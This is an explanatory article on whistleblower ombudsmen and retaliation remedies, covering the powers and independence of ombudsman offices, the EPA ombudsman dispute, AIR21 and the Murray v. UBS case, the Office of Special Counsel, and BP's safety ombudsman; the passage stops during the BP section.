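# Ombudsmen for safety whistleblowers in regulated technology: independence, powers over retaliation, and results

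## What an ombudsman is and what powers it can hold

An ombudsman is an office that takes complaints outside the chain of command and tries to get them resolved. The word is Swedish and means "representative". Sweden's parliament elected the first modern ombudsman in 1810 to watch over judges and civil servants, and many other countries later created similar offices for citizens with complaints against the state. Companies, universities and hospitals have since used the title for advisers to their own staff, and some legislatures have set up agencies for whistleblowers that do some of the same work.

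A worker who makes a safety report (a disclosure that a product, site or practice may endanger people) may deal with any of these offices, and what happens next depends heavily on which one. Few can stop a dismissal, but some can demand documents from the employer and publish what they find, while others can only listen, explain the options and pass on a message.

### Origins and types

According to *The Office was established in 1809*, a history by Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsmen, King Charles XII appointed a Supreme Ombudsman in 1713 to make sure that judges and officials obeyed the law, with power to prosecute those who did not. The king was in Turkey, had been abroad for almost 13 years, and had lost control of the administration at home. After a later king was deposed, the constitution of 1809 gave the Riksdag (the parliament) its own ombudsman, independent of the executive. This official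 was also a prosecutor, who either dropped a case or took it to court. Over time the ombudsmen began to let minor offenders off with an admonition, a practice the Riksdag formally accepted in 1915, and their work gradually shifted from punishment towards advice.

Sweden's ombudsmen still have the old power. Under the present constitution, as set out in the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Instrument of Government*, an ombudsman may start legal proceedings, read the records of courts and authorities, and call on a public prosecutor for help. Most later ombudsman offices have much less power. Finland followed Sweden in 1919 and Denmark in 1955, according to nordics.info, and the idea reached the United States in the early 1960s.

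The Swedish ombudsman and those modelled on it are called *classical* ombudsmen. A law creates the office, which usually answers to a parliament. It investigates complaints about public bodies, mostly from members of the public, and publishes recommendations.

An *organizational* ombudsman is a confidential, neutral and informal adviser inside an organization, who makes no formal findings. This type developed in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and usually works under a charter that the organization's leaders have accepted. According to the background report to the American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026), such an adviser coaches people through conflicts, mediates, carries messages between the parties, and warns senior leaders about patterns without naming anyone.

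The lawyers' association also recognizes an "advocate" ombudsman, who speaks for a vulnerable group such as residents of care homes. A related body, the *statutory whistleblower office*, matters more for safety reporting. It is an agency created by law to receive workers' disclosures or their complaints of retaliation, and it shares the ombudsman's name or function. Canada's Public Sector Integrity Commissioner and the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority are examples. The name can be misleading. The US House of Representatives has a whistleblower ombuds office, but it advises congressional offices and has no power over employers.

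Some companies add to the confusion by calling a compliance officer an "ombudsman", although the officer serves as a formal reporting channel and does not promise neutrality or near-complete confidentiality. Workers have to read an office's charter or statute to learn how it will handle what they say, because the title alone does not show this.

### The powers, from weakest to strongest

The powers below run from those that depend on the employer's goodwill to those that override it.

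1. Advise. The office explains the worker's options and where a formal complaint would go. The employer need never know.
2. Mediate. The office carries messages or brings the two sides together. Any settlement needs the consent of both.
3. Investigate, with or without compelled documents. In the weaker form the office interviews whoever agrees to talk and reads whatever the employer hands over. In the stronger form the law obliges the employer to produce records and witnesses, and a court can enforce the demand.
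4. Recommend. The office tells the employer what it ought to do. The employer may refuse, though some laws oblige it to reply by a deadline.
5. Publish. The office makes its findings public, along with any refusal to act on them.
6. Refer to a tribunal. The office cannot decide the case, but it can bring the case before a body that does.
7. Grant interim relief. The office issues a temporary order that stops or reverses an alleged act of retaliation until someone decides the case.
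8. Issue binding orders. The office itself decides, and the employer must comply or appeal.

Few offices hold every power up to a certain level and none above it. An ombudsman may have subpoena power but no authority to issue orders, and an adviser with no right to investigate may still suggest changes to management. As a rough guide, organizational ombudsmen have the first two powers and can make some general recommendations, while classical ombudsmen have the powers up to and including publication. Most ombuds in US federal agencies make no binding decisions and offer no formal process of redress, according to a 2016 draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure.

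For a worwho has already lost a salary, the biggest gain on this list comes when an ombudsman can provide interim relief as well as publish reports. A critical report may embarrass the employer into settling, but the worker still goes without wages in the meantime.

### Why a confidential neutral cannot also investigate

Organizational ombudsmen can hear about dangers but have no authority to investigate formally, adjudicate or redress wrongs. They call this restriction "informality" and regard it as the basis of their work. Rowe and MacAllister (2025), in *The Unique—and Effective—Quartet of Standards of Practice of Organizational Ombuds*, argue that the profession's four standards (independence, impartiality, confidentiality and informality) depend on one another, and that informality supports the other three.

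There are three arguments against giving an ombudsman authority to respond to complaints or investigate them formally. The first concerns legal notice. If a worker reports harassment to someone with authority to respond, a court may treat the employer as having been told, and the employer then has a duty to act. An ombudsman with that authority could no longer promise visitors that nothing will happen without their consent. The second is that a formal investigation produces case files, which managers or litigants can reasonably demand to see. The third is that an investigator has to decide whose account to believe, and is then no longer neutral.

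A fair inquiry normally has to tell the accused what they are supposed to have done, but in a team of six, the details of a safety complaint may be enough to identify who made it.

Rowe and MacAllister write from inside the profession and in its own journal, and they do not compare outcomes between offices that keep all four standards and offices that do not. The legal part of their argument is still hard to dispute, but it shows only that an investigator cannot offer near-absolute secrecy, or neutrality that lasts to the end of the case. An investigator can offer some confidentiality and some neutrality, as classical ombudsmen do when they protect their sources and begin each case impartially.

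In February 2026 the American Bar Association urged states to adopt a model act that would shield an organizational ombudsman's conversations and notes from disclosure, with a few exceptions. Courts do not reliably recognize such a privilege now, so an ombudsman who receives a subpoena may have to choose between breaking a promise of confidentiality and risking contempt of court. In return, the act would bar the ombudsman from conducting formal investigations for the organization, deciding appeals or taking part in disciplinary proceedings.

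Confidentiality has drawbacks for the person with a safety concern. The profession's latest draft standards, described in Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026), explicitly state that telling an organizational ombudsman does not count as telling the company. If the worker later has to prove that the employer knew about the report, the ombudsman will have destroyed any identifying notes and will resist testifying. The ombudsman may break confidentiality when there is an imminent risk of serious harm, but the ombudsman alone judges when this exception applies, and a design flaw that may hurt someone in three years is not obviously an imminent risk. An employer that wants both a safe place to talk and a body that establishes facts therefore needs two offices, and the first should tell every visitor how to reach the second.

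### Independence in parts that an outsider can check

Nearly every ombudsman claims to be independent. Readers can test this claim by checking the office's statute, charter or budget to see who appoints and removes its head, how long the head serves, who controls its money and staff, to whom it reports, and what it may read and publish.

Two sets of standards describe what an ombudsman is and what powers it can hold. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, wrote the *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), known as the Venice Principles. These 25 principles are for classical ombudsmen, which by then existed in more than 140 states. The second set comes from the International Ombuds Association, the professional body for organizational ombudsmen. Its *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January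 2026* (2026) prints the existing text, used below, beside proposed changes.

| What to check | Venice Principles | International Ombuds Association |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Preferably parliament, by a qualified majority, after a public call for candidates | No rule |
| Removal | Parliament, or a court at its request, on a closed list of legal grounds | No rule |
| Term | Longer than the appointing body's own; preferably a single term of at least seven years | No rule |
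| Budget | Adequate by law; no cut during the year unless other state institutions generally face one | The ombuds manages it; no rule on who sets it |
| Reporting line | Annual report to parliament; no instructions from any authority | The highest authority possible within the organization |
| Staff | The ombudsman recruits them | The ombuds selects them |
| Records | Unrestricted access that a court can enforce, even to privileged papers | Relevant information, as the informal role requires and the law permits |
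| Publication | Reports are public | Data and trends, in a form that protects confidences |

The two agree on little besides staff. Part of the difference comes from informality, because an adviser who makes no findings does not need a right to seize documents. In May 2026, the International Ombudsman Institute, which represents classical offices, adopted an ethics guide whose seven core principles do not include informality (Ombuds Blog, *International Ombudsman Institute Adopts Ethical Principles Guide*, 2026).

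The three empty cells at the top right are harder to justify. An organizational ombudsman may control the office's budget and staff and still be subject to dismissal at will by a chief executive. The "highest authority possible" inside a company is often the people whose decision a serious safety report calls into question. The draft that the association sent to its members in June 2026 partly addresses these problems. It forbids retaliation against ombuds staff and people who use the office, and it would no longer let an organization claim to follow the standards while leaving some of them out, though like any professional standard it would bind only employers that adopt it.

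The Venice Principles also have gaps when applied to safety whistleblowers in regulated technology. Under them, ombudsmen should give particular attention and protection to whistleblowers, but only to those within the public sector. They cover private firms that deliver public services, but not ordinary manufacturers. They also set a demanding standard for terms of office, which Sweden would once have failed because its ombudsmen served one-year terms until 1941.

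Neither set of standards gives the ombudsman power to order an employer to do anything, which is the power that matters most to a dismissed worker. The Venice Principles come closest. They give the ombudsman an enforceable right to a reply, and where national law allows, a complaint to the ombudsman may pause the deadline for going to court.

### The EPA's national ombudsman

A dispute at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2001 and 2002 shows why the parts need separate checks. The EPA's ombudsman handled the public's complaints about hazardous waste and was not a whistleblower office, but the dispute was entirely about independence, and Congress's auditors documented it closely.

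Congress created the EPA ombudsman's post in 1984. Its statutory authorization lapsed in 1988, but the EPA kept the post as a matter of policy. *Hazardous Waste* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), found that the ombudsman worked inside the Office of Solid Waste and Emergency Response, whose decisions he investigated, and that its managers controlled his budget and staff. The report recommended moving him out of that office and giving him a separate budget and the power to hire and fire staff.

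The EPA acted on the first half in November 2001, when it announced that the ombudsman would move to its Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor and investigator. The ombudsman, Robert Martin, sued. According to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Ombudsman Reauthorization Act of 2002* (2002), a court dismissed the case on April 12, 2002 because Martin had not first exhausted his administrative remedies, the transfer took effect the next day, and he resigned on April 22. That June he told senators that his function "is gone; it's destroyed", according to Government Executive's *Senators challenge EPA’s transfer of ombudsman* (2002).

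GAO's *Environmental Protection* (2002) records that the Inspector General initially assigned eight full-time staff to sort the old case files, more than double the earlier number, and that the ombudsman's remit now covered all EPA programmes. But an Assistant Inspector General controlled the budget and staff. The ombudsman could no longer choose which complaints to investigate, a freedom he had even in the old location, and new complaints had to compete with the Inspector General's other priorities. The office also stopped mediating, because the law bars inspectors general from taking on an agency's operating duties.

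GAO concluded that the EPA would have "an ombudsman in name only" if the role moved into the inspector general's office. The EPA had argued, reasonably, that the move gave the ombudsman the inspector general's separate appropriation and statutory guarantee of independence. It added that the ombudsmen at the Food and Drug Administration and the Internal Revenue Service were no freer. GAO rejected both points, noting that those two ombudsmen reported to the heads of their agencies, had their own allocations and set their own priorities. It also found that an inspector general who runs the ombudsman's office cannot independently audit it.

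I think GAO has the stronger argument on the narrow question of the ombudsman's own freedom, but the EPA has a point about distance from the managers under investigation. The EPA kept the arrangement. GAO had recommended that the agency reconsider it, and closed that recommendation as "not implemented".

A Senate bill would have given the EPA ombudsman more independence and power. The President would have appointed the ombudsman, with the Senate's consent, for five years, and could have removed the ombudsman only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The office would have had its own budget line, subpoena power and the right to hold public hearings, but its recommendations would still have been nonbinding. The bill had stalled by November 2002, according to the headline of Government Executive's *Bill to liberate EPA ombudsman languishes* (2002), and it never became law.

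### Retaliation and remedies

The ombudsman's chief investigator, Hugh Kaufman, lost his role in the same reorganization and filed a whistleblower complaint. After an initial investigation, the Labor Department made a preliminary finding that the EPA had removed his duties in reprisal for doing the job too well. The EPA appealed. This account comes from *EPA Fights Legal Bid to Re-Open World Trade Center Probe*, a press release from PEER, a campaign group whose lawyer was assisting Kaufman.

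*Retaliation* is harm to a worker's job, pay, career or standing because of a safety report. Some laws use the term reprisal or detriment. Dismissal is the most obvious form, but Kaufman's complaint concerned lost duties and an involuntary transfer, and an employer can also withhold a promotion, write a poor appraisal or warn other firms against hiring the worker. The causal link is the difficult part of the definition, because employers usually offer another reason for their decision. The law therefore has to set how large a part the report must have played. Many US statutes use a contributing-factor test, which requires only that the report played some part.

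Remedies differ in when they apply and whom they help. Interim relief keeps the worker in the job, or at least on the payroll, during the dispute. A *make-whole remedy* comes at the end and aims to put the worker where they would have been without the retaliation, typically through reinstatement with back pay and a corrected personnel file. Compensation can cover what reinstatement does not, such as distress or a damaged reputation. A fine or disciplinary action falls on the employer or the responsible manager and may deter future retaliation, but it does not help the present worker. None of these remedies fixes the hazard the worker reported, which needs a separate order or decision.

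Ombudsmen seldom control how retaliation complaints are handled. The Senate bill protected people who took part in an ombudsman's inquiry, including employees of private firms, but it sent their retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor. It gave them 180 days to file. The committee noted that many other environmental statutes allowed about 30 days, which was often too short for an employee to discover the violation and complain. Under a deadline that short, a worker who spends the filing period in informal talks with an ombudsman can lose the formal claim.

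### How to read an office's record

Only an office's record shows whether it uses the powers its charter grants. Six measures cover most of that record: how many people use the office, what share of complaints it investigates, how many it upholds, how long it takes, what remedies workers obtain, and whether the employer follows its advice.

The *substantiation rate*, the share of decided complaints that an office upholds, is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose an office receives 200 retaliation complaints. It rejects 120 at the first screening, 30 are withdrawn or settled, and it investigates the remaining 50 and upholds 10. The rate is 20% of investigated cases, about 6% if screening rejections also count as decisions, and 5% of all complaints received. An office can report whichever figure makes it look best. A low rate may reflect weak complaints, a strict legal test or a timid investigator.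 Settlements make the rate even harder to interpret, since employers have good reason to settle the strongest cases early.

The average time to close a case leaves out cases that are still open, which are often the oldest. An ombudsman should report remedies as the number of people reinstated or paid, because "resolved" can mean that the worker gave up.

GAO publishes what happened to each of its recommendations. This is a useful model for tracking whether advice is followed, although readers also need to check what was done in each case. GAO marked two of the eight recommendations in its 2001 report on the EPA as implemented. Both concerned the agency's part-time regional ombudsmen, who also worked in the programmes they were meant to investigate. The Inspector General addressed this by abolishing the title.

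Organizational ombudsmen are hard to judge on most of these measures because they keep no permanent case records and make no findings. They can publish how many people visited and what kinds of concerns they raised, and can survey visitors anonymously about whether the visit helped.

Offices report the number of complaints more readily than any other figure, but readers can learn very little from it alone. It is the product of two unknowns, the number of problems that workers notice and the chance that someone who notices one will report it. Twenty reports could mean that workers noticed 25 problems and reported 80% of them, or noticed 200 and reported 10%. Rowe and MacAllister found in earlier research that people with vital information often see personal risks in coming forward, or do not know where to go. Not knowing about the office can keep the number down as effectively as fear. Sweden's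 ombudsman received only about 8,000 complaints in its first hundred years, or about 80 a year, but this does not prove that the country's administration was faultless.

Complaints may be few because a workplace is safe or because staff are keeping quiet, and telling which requires evidence from outside the ombudsman's office. Anonymous surveys can show whether staff have seen a hazard and not reported it. Inspections and accident inquiries can show whether workers knew of a danger that no one had reported. If complaints drop sharply just after a colleague who complained loses their job, but inspectors still find as many faults as before, fear is the more likely explanation.

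## How US agencies and courts remedy retaliation

A dismissed worker in the United States can bring a retaliation claim without an ombudsman. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, handles such claims under 25 federal laws, and federal employees have a separate route through the Office of Special Counsel. An ombudsman's office is worth having only if it adds something to these routes, such as confidentiality or attention to the hazard itself.

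The airline safety law of 2000, known as AIR21, is a useful standard for comparing other whistleblower laws. It is stronger than the general workplace-safety law because it allows a worker's reinstatement before any hearing. Congress has copied its rules of proof into laws on securities, food and cars.

### An airline claim from start to finish

Suppose a mechanic tells a supervisor that colleagues are signing off inspections they never did, and the airline fires the mechanic three weeks later. OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* reproduces the statute, which covers airlines, aircraft manufacturers, and their contractors and suppliers. The steps below come from the department's procedural rule, eCFR's *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints Under Section 519*, which still mentions only air carriers and their contractors.

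The mechanic must file a complaint within 90 days of the airline announcing its decision. The complaint must be in writing but needs no special form. OSHA sends a copy to the airline and notifies the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which deals with the inspections separately. The complaint must allege that the mechanic made a protected report, that the airline knew or suspected it, that the mechanic suffered some unfavourable action, and that the circumstances suggest a link between the report and the action. A dismissal soon after the report is normally enough to suggest that link. The airline has 20 days to reply in writing or ask for a meeting.

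OSHA must issue its findings within 60 days of the complaint. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the airline retaliated, it issues a preliminary order that can include reinstatement, back pay and damages. Before ordering reinstatement, it must give the airline the substance of the evidence and ten business days to answer. Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing. An objection suspends payments but not reinstatement, which takes effect when the airline receives the order. The rule makes an exception for workers whom the airline shows to be a security risk.

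An administrative law judge in the Labor Department hears the case afresh instead of reviewing OSHA's findings, so a mechanic whose complaint OSHA dismissed can still win. The judge's ruling takes effect at once whether it orders or denies reinstatement, so a mechanic who got the job back before the hearing may lose it again afterward. The losing side has ten business days to petition the department's Administrative Review Board, whose decisions the Secretary of Labor may choose to review. After that, the losing side has 60 days to go to a federal court of appeals.

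Preliminary reinstatement orders can be hard to enforce. The department's rule lets a worker sue in federal court to enforce one, but the statute's enforcement clauses refer to orders issued under the paragraph on final orders, and preliminary orders are issued under a different paragraph. In 2006 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, declined to enforce a preliminary reinstatement order in a securities case, *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies*, though the judges in the majority gave different reasons. An employer willing to litigate may be able to keep the worker off the job for some time.

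Under AIR21, a worker such as an airline mechanic also has no simple way to bypass the Labor Department when it is slow, and has to wait for its decision. A securities whistleblower, by contrast, can move the case to federal court if the department has not decided it within 180 days.

### The contributing-factor test

At the hearing the mechanic must prove, to the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", that the safety report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. If the mechanic succeeds, the airline can still avoid liability by proving with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the mechanic anyway. This standard is stricter than the mechanic's but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

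Some invented variations on the case show how the two burdens work:

- **The mechanic fails.** The manager signed the dismissal letter two days before the report and had no idea that one was coming. The airline does not need a defence.
- **The mechanic succeeds and the airline fails.** The manager complained by email about "the inspection business" a week before the dismissal. The airline blames lateness, and the mechanic was indeed late four times, but two colleagues with worse records received only warnings.
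- **The mechanic succeeds and so does the airline.** The same email exists, but the mechanic had also failed a drug test. The airline produces records showing that it dismissed all nine mechanics who failed the test in the previous five years, none of whom had reported anything.

In the last version the mechanic gets nothing, even though the report was one of the manager's reasons. The evidence in these examples is typical. The National Law Review lists close timing, hostility towards the report and worse treatment than colleagues received among the ways to show that a report was a contributing factor.

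Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, brought the leading case on the test. He had to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities were independent, and he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant them. UBS fired him in February 2012, shortly after his second complaint and a few months after a very strong performance review. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report securities fraud. The Act adopts AIR21's burdens of proof, so the courts' reading of the test matters to airline workers too.

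A jury found for Murray, but the Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). The Court held that a whistleblower does not have to show that the employer acted out of ill will. An employer that moves a worker because of a report breaks the law even if it believes the worker will be happier elsewhere.

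UBS had objected that innocent employers would be punished. For example, a client might leave because of what an employee reported, and the company might then cut the employee's post because there was no work left. The Court replied that the employer's defence already covers this case, because the company wins if it would also have cut the post had the client left for some other reason.

That answer gives employers more leeway than the main result suggests. If a safety report grounds an aircraft and the airline loses a contract as a result, the airline may lawfully dismiss the person who made the report. It must prove that it would have cut the same job if it had lost the contract for any other reason. This will be hard to prove if the person's colleagues on the contract kept their jobs.

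Murray's case then went back to the Second Circuit, which threw out the verdict again. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any ..." the decision to dismiss. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges found this too broad, because the report must have helped to cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower, where the report affects how the dismissal comes about but is not a reason for it. The third judge dissented. In a footnote, the majority listed decisions from ten other federal appeals courts that use the wording it rejected, but noted that none of them had considered whether the phrase belonged in jury instructions.

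The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). Murray had won before a jury and in the Supreme Court, but almost 14 years after his dismissal he still had no award he could collect. The narrower reading governs federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. It probably changes few outcomes where the evidence is strong, but it gives employers in those states another ground for appeal.

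### What a make-whole award contains

Under AIR21, a worker who wins is entitled to reinstatement on the same terms, back pay, compensatory damages and, on request, reasonable legal costs. The statute does not mention interest, but Labor Department judges normally add it to back pay. OSHA's (2020) rule under the food safety law explicitly lists interest, along with reinstatement with the seniority the worker would have had.

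The figures below are invented. The mechanic earned $8,000 a month, had no work for six months, then earned $5,000 a month elsewhere for a year before winning the case. Simple interest of 0.5% a month runs from the end of each month in which the mechanic lost pay.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pay lost while out of work | 6 × $8,000 | $48,000 |
| Pay lost in the lower-paid job | 12 × ($8,000 − $5,000) | $36,000 |
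| Interest on back pay | $3,480 + $990 | $4,470 |
| Compensatory damages for distress | Set by the judge | $25,000 |
| **Subtotal for the mechanic** | | **$113,470** |
| Lawyer's fees | 220 hours × $400 | $88,000 |
| Expert witness | | $7,000 |
| **Total cost to the airline** | | **$208,470** |

The airline also has to reinstate the mechanic. If OSHA had ordered reinstatement three months after the dismissal and the airline had complied, the lost pay would have been $24,000 instead of $84,000. Interim relief can therefore save an employer money and protect the worker, unless the employer expects the worker to give up before the hearing.

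Legal fees can exceed the worker's losses. The trial court awarded Murray $903,300 in damages and $1.769 million for fees and costs, before the appeals court vacated the judgment. Without a right to recover fees, few workers could afford a case like his even if they were sure to win. Under AIR21, a worker who brings a frivolous claim can be liable for at most $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

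### How often workers win

OSHA received 14,125 whistleblower complaints in fiscal year 2025, opened 3,352 cases and completed 3,245, according to its budget request for 2027. The request does not give the outcomes. The last full breakdown of outcomes, in OSHA's statistics for 2018 to 2023, counts determinations, and a single case can produce more than one.

| Outcome | All laws, 2023 | AIR21, 2018–2023 |
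|---|---|---|
| Found to have merit | 23 (0.6%) | 13 (2.7%) |
| Settled | 868 (23.8%) | 81 (16.7%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59.0%) | 330 (68.2%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15.4%) | 60 (12.4%) |
| Moved to federal court | 42 (1.2%) | 0 |
| Total | 3,649 | 484 |

Workers very rarely win formally at this stage. Of the cases that ended in either a finding of merit or a dismissal, about 1% were found to have merit across all laws in 2023, and just under 4% under AIR21 over the six years. Airline workers obtained 13 findings of merit in that time, or about two a year.

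OSHA counts settlements as positive outcomes, which raises the positive share to 24% for all laws in 2023 and 19% for AIR21. But its tables do not give the sums paid or how many workers returned to their jobs, and a settlement may provide a year's salary or only a neutral reference. The tables also leave out later rulings by administrative law judges, who sometimes find for workers whose complaints OSHA dismissed. OSHA's figures therefore understate how many workers eventually win, but they are a good guide to what a worker can expect in the first months.

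About 70% of complaints fall under the general workplace-safety law. If OSHA finds retaliation under that law, it cannot order reinstatement and has to refer the case to the Labor Department's lawyers, who decide whether to sue. A worker who reports a missing guard on a factory machine therefore has a weaker claim than the airline mechanic.

Delay is harder to measure. The average pending investigation was 151 days old in 2025, down from more than 180 the year before, after OSHA set up special teams to clear the oldest cases. This average covers open cases under all 25 laws and doesn't measure the time it takes to reach a decision, but it is two and a half times the 60 days that AIR21 allows for findings.

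The programme is also shrinking. OSHA had the equivalent of 145 full-time whistleblower staff in 2023 and budgeted for 114 in 2026. For 2027 it proposed to keep 76 and move enforcement of AIR21 and 23 other laws to a new Office of Civil Rights in the same department, arguing that those cases had slowed its work on workplace safety. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey, in *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, calculates that 38 posts would move, roughly in proportion to the caseload. The firm, which advises employers, notes that the department has not explained how the new office would operate. The airline mechanic would keep the same rights, but different investigators would have to meet the deadlines.

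Whistleblowers have low success rates outside the United States too. In March 2021 the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that represents whistleblowers, published *Are Whistleblowing Laws Working?*, a study of retaliation cases in many countries. Many national whistleblower laws had produced few or no published decisions by then, and workers had lost most of the cases the study found. Published decisions leave out settlements and cases that never reached a tribunal, so they don't show how many workers the laws helped. But the small number of decisions suggests that a whistleblower law may go unused after it passes.

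### Federal employees and the Office of Special Counsel

Most federal civil servants take retaliation complaints to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an agency with a single head whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. OSC resembles an ombud office more than OSHA does, because it investigates and negotiates but cannot order a remedy. If an agency refuses to correct the retaliation, OSC can bring the case before the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member tribunal for the civil service, and ask for corrective action such as reinstatement and back pay. It can also ask a single board member to suspend a dismissal for 45 days while OSC investigates. If OSC closes a retaliation complaint, or has not acted within 120 days, the employee can take the case to the board without OSC.

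OSC separately receives disclosures of wrongdoing and danger. It received 1,757 in fiscal year 2024, 57% more than the average of the previous five years, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OSC Highlights National Whistleblower Day Requirement in 2024 Accomplishments*. In 99% of cases it decided within 45 days whether to refer the matter for investigation. None of these figures measures how many people who suffered retaliation got their jobs back.

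The law gives the Special Counsel a five-year term and lets the President end it early only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On February 7, 2025, the White House dismissed Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger, who had served less than a year, in an email that gave no reason. A federal judge temporarily reinstated Dellinger and then ruled the dismissal unlawful. On March 5, an appeals court allowed the removal to take effect while the government appealed, and Dellinger dropped the case the next day.

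Between the two dismissals, Dellinger sought stays on a large scale. OSC argued that the administration had ignored the rules for mass layoffs in dismissing thousands of probationary employees. The board suspended six of the dismissals in late February and those of more than 5,000 Agriculture Department staff on March 5. These workers were not whistleblowers, but the episode shows how quickly the board can grant stays when the head of OSC is willing to seek them.

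In February 2025, President Trump dismissed one of the board's members, Cathy Harris, and another retired at the end of the month. Lower courts reinstated Harris more than once, but the Supreme Court, in emergency orders, let the President remove members of this board and of two other agencies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). With one member left, the board had no quorum until the Senate confirmed a second in October 2025. Its administrative judges kept deciding cases and the remaining member could still grant stays, but the board could not rule on appeals, so an agency that lost before a judge could appeal and leave the employee waiting for a final decision. The board had also lacked a quorum for five years between 2017 and 2022, when a backlog of more than 3,000 cases built up.

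On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the President's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The ruling overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed such restrictions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal, citing the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

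The Court did not rule on the Special Counsel or the Merit Systems Protection Board. A defender of their independence could argue that both deal with the government as an employer, while the majority described executive power chiefly as action against private parties. In *Seila Law* (2020), which ended removal protection for the head of the consumer finance agency, the Court noted that the Special Counsel's office has limited jurisdiction and does not bind private parties. But in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), it held that the breadth of an agency's powers does not determine whether Congress may limit the President's power to remove its head. A Special Counsel whom the President dismisses without cause would now probably lose in court.

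According to the Congressional Research Service, *Slaughter* may also affect the protection from dismissal of administrative law judges, including those who hear the airline mechanic's case. The Service notes that Congress could still require an agency to have a minimum number of members before it can act. That would give the Senate some leverage, since it can refuse to confirm new members, but such a rule at the Merit Systems Protection Board left employees waiting for final decisions.

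## BP's ombudsman for oil workers

From 2006 until at least 2011, anyone who worked for BP in the United States could take a safety concern to a retired federal judge whom the company paid. The judge's office could investigate concerns and make recommendations, which is more than most organizational ombudsmen can do. It could not force anyone to hand over documents or to reinstate a worker, and BP could end the arrangement by letting a contract lapse.

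### Why BP appointed a judge

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 170. A year later a corroded pipeline at Prudhoe Bay, the oil field BP ran on Alaska's North Slope, spilled more than 200,000 gallons of oil, and nobody noticed for nearly a week. After a second leak in August 2006, BP shut down part of the field.

BP had already been warned that its Alaska workers were afraid to speak up. A 2004 inquiry found a "climate of perceived intimidation and threatened retaliation" there, according to ProPublica's *BP to Shutter the Safety Watchdog Despite Rise in Employee Concerns*. Outside investigators later found much the same in the department that monitored corrosion at Prudhoe Bay. CNNMoney's *BP 'fell short' on pipeline, execs admit* (2006) reported that BP's Alaska president told Congress the company had moved the department's head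 out of the state as a result.

On September 5, 2006, BP named Stanley Sporkin, a retired district judge and former CIA general counsel, as its ombudsman. Two days later, at the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing *BP's Pipeline Spills at Prudhoe Bay* (2006), BP America chairman Robert Malone said that workers had been raising concerns and that the trouble was sometimes "our responsiveness", according to The Washington Times (2006). CNN's *BP plans to get rid of safety watchdog, sources say* (Griffin and Fitzpatrick, 2010) reports that BP set up the office under pressure from Congress, and the timing fits that account.

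Sporkin's first task was to review every allegation North Slope workers had made since 2000, when BP bought the oil company ARCO, according to Oil & Gas Online (2006). The deputy ombudsman was Billie Garde, a lawyer who had represented oil and gas whistleblowers for decades. Garde had also done contract work on employee concerns for BP and other Alaska oil companies, which some workers later held against the office.

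### Who controlled the office and how it worked

BP paid for the office under a contract whose financial terms it kept confidential. The contract ran for short periods, and by 2010 BP had extended it twice. Malone had recruited Sporkin, and Malone's successor, Lamar McKay, approved the extension to June 2011. Sporkin also dealt directly with the heads of BP's businesses, such as BP Exploration Alaska. This put the office outside the management of any one oil field, but it still depended on BP's top US executive for its funding and continued existence.

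At first Sporkin had a staff of two to run a 24-hour call center, Beard (2006) reported in *BP gets an ombudsman*. By 2010 the office had five full-time staff and a budget for outside investigators, according to *BP Plans to Close its US Safety Watchdog*, a Guardian article reprinted by Neftegaz.RU. Both employees and contractors could use the office, which matters because contractors do much of the industry's dangerous work. They could stay anonymous, or give their names and ask the office not to pass them on.

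The office sorted concerns into three levels: level 1 for threats to safety or equipment integrity, level 2 for matters that could affect safety, and level 3 for personnel disputes. It then investigated, using engineers and lawyers when needed, and sent recommendations to BP. The worker who had raised the concern received a briefing.

Sporkin's office decided whether allegations were true, and its conclusions could go against the person who had called. A worker might have expected an organizational ombudsman instead, because BP's sustainability report for 2006 described Sporkin as a "neutral and supportive adviser", according to 3BL Media. The office also had to rely on cooperation. AP's *BP Considers Ending Whistleblower Program* describes a letter in which Sporkin wrote that some contractors resisted giving the office information.

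### What workers reported

That letter, dated February 3, 2010, is the fullest public account of the office's caseload. Sporkin wrote it to the head of BP Exploration Alaska, who needed answers for a congressional inquiry. Jason Leopold published its main figures in *BP's Ombudsman Gave Congress Wrong Information*, an article for the news site Truthout. The office had registered 202 concerns since 2006, 112 of them from Alaska, and had 57 investigations under way.

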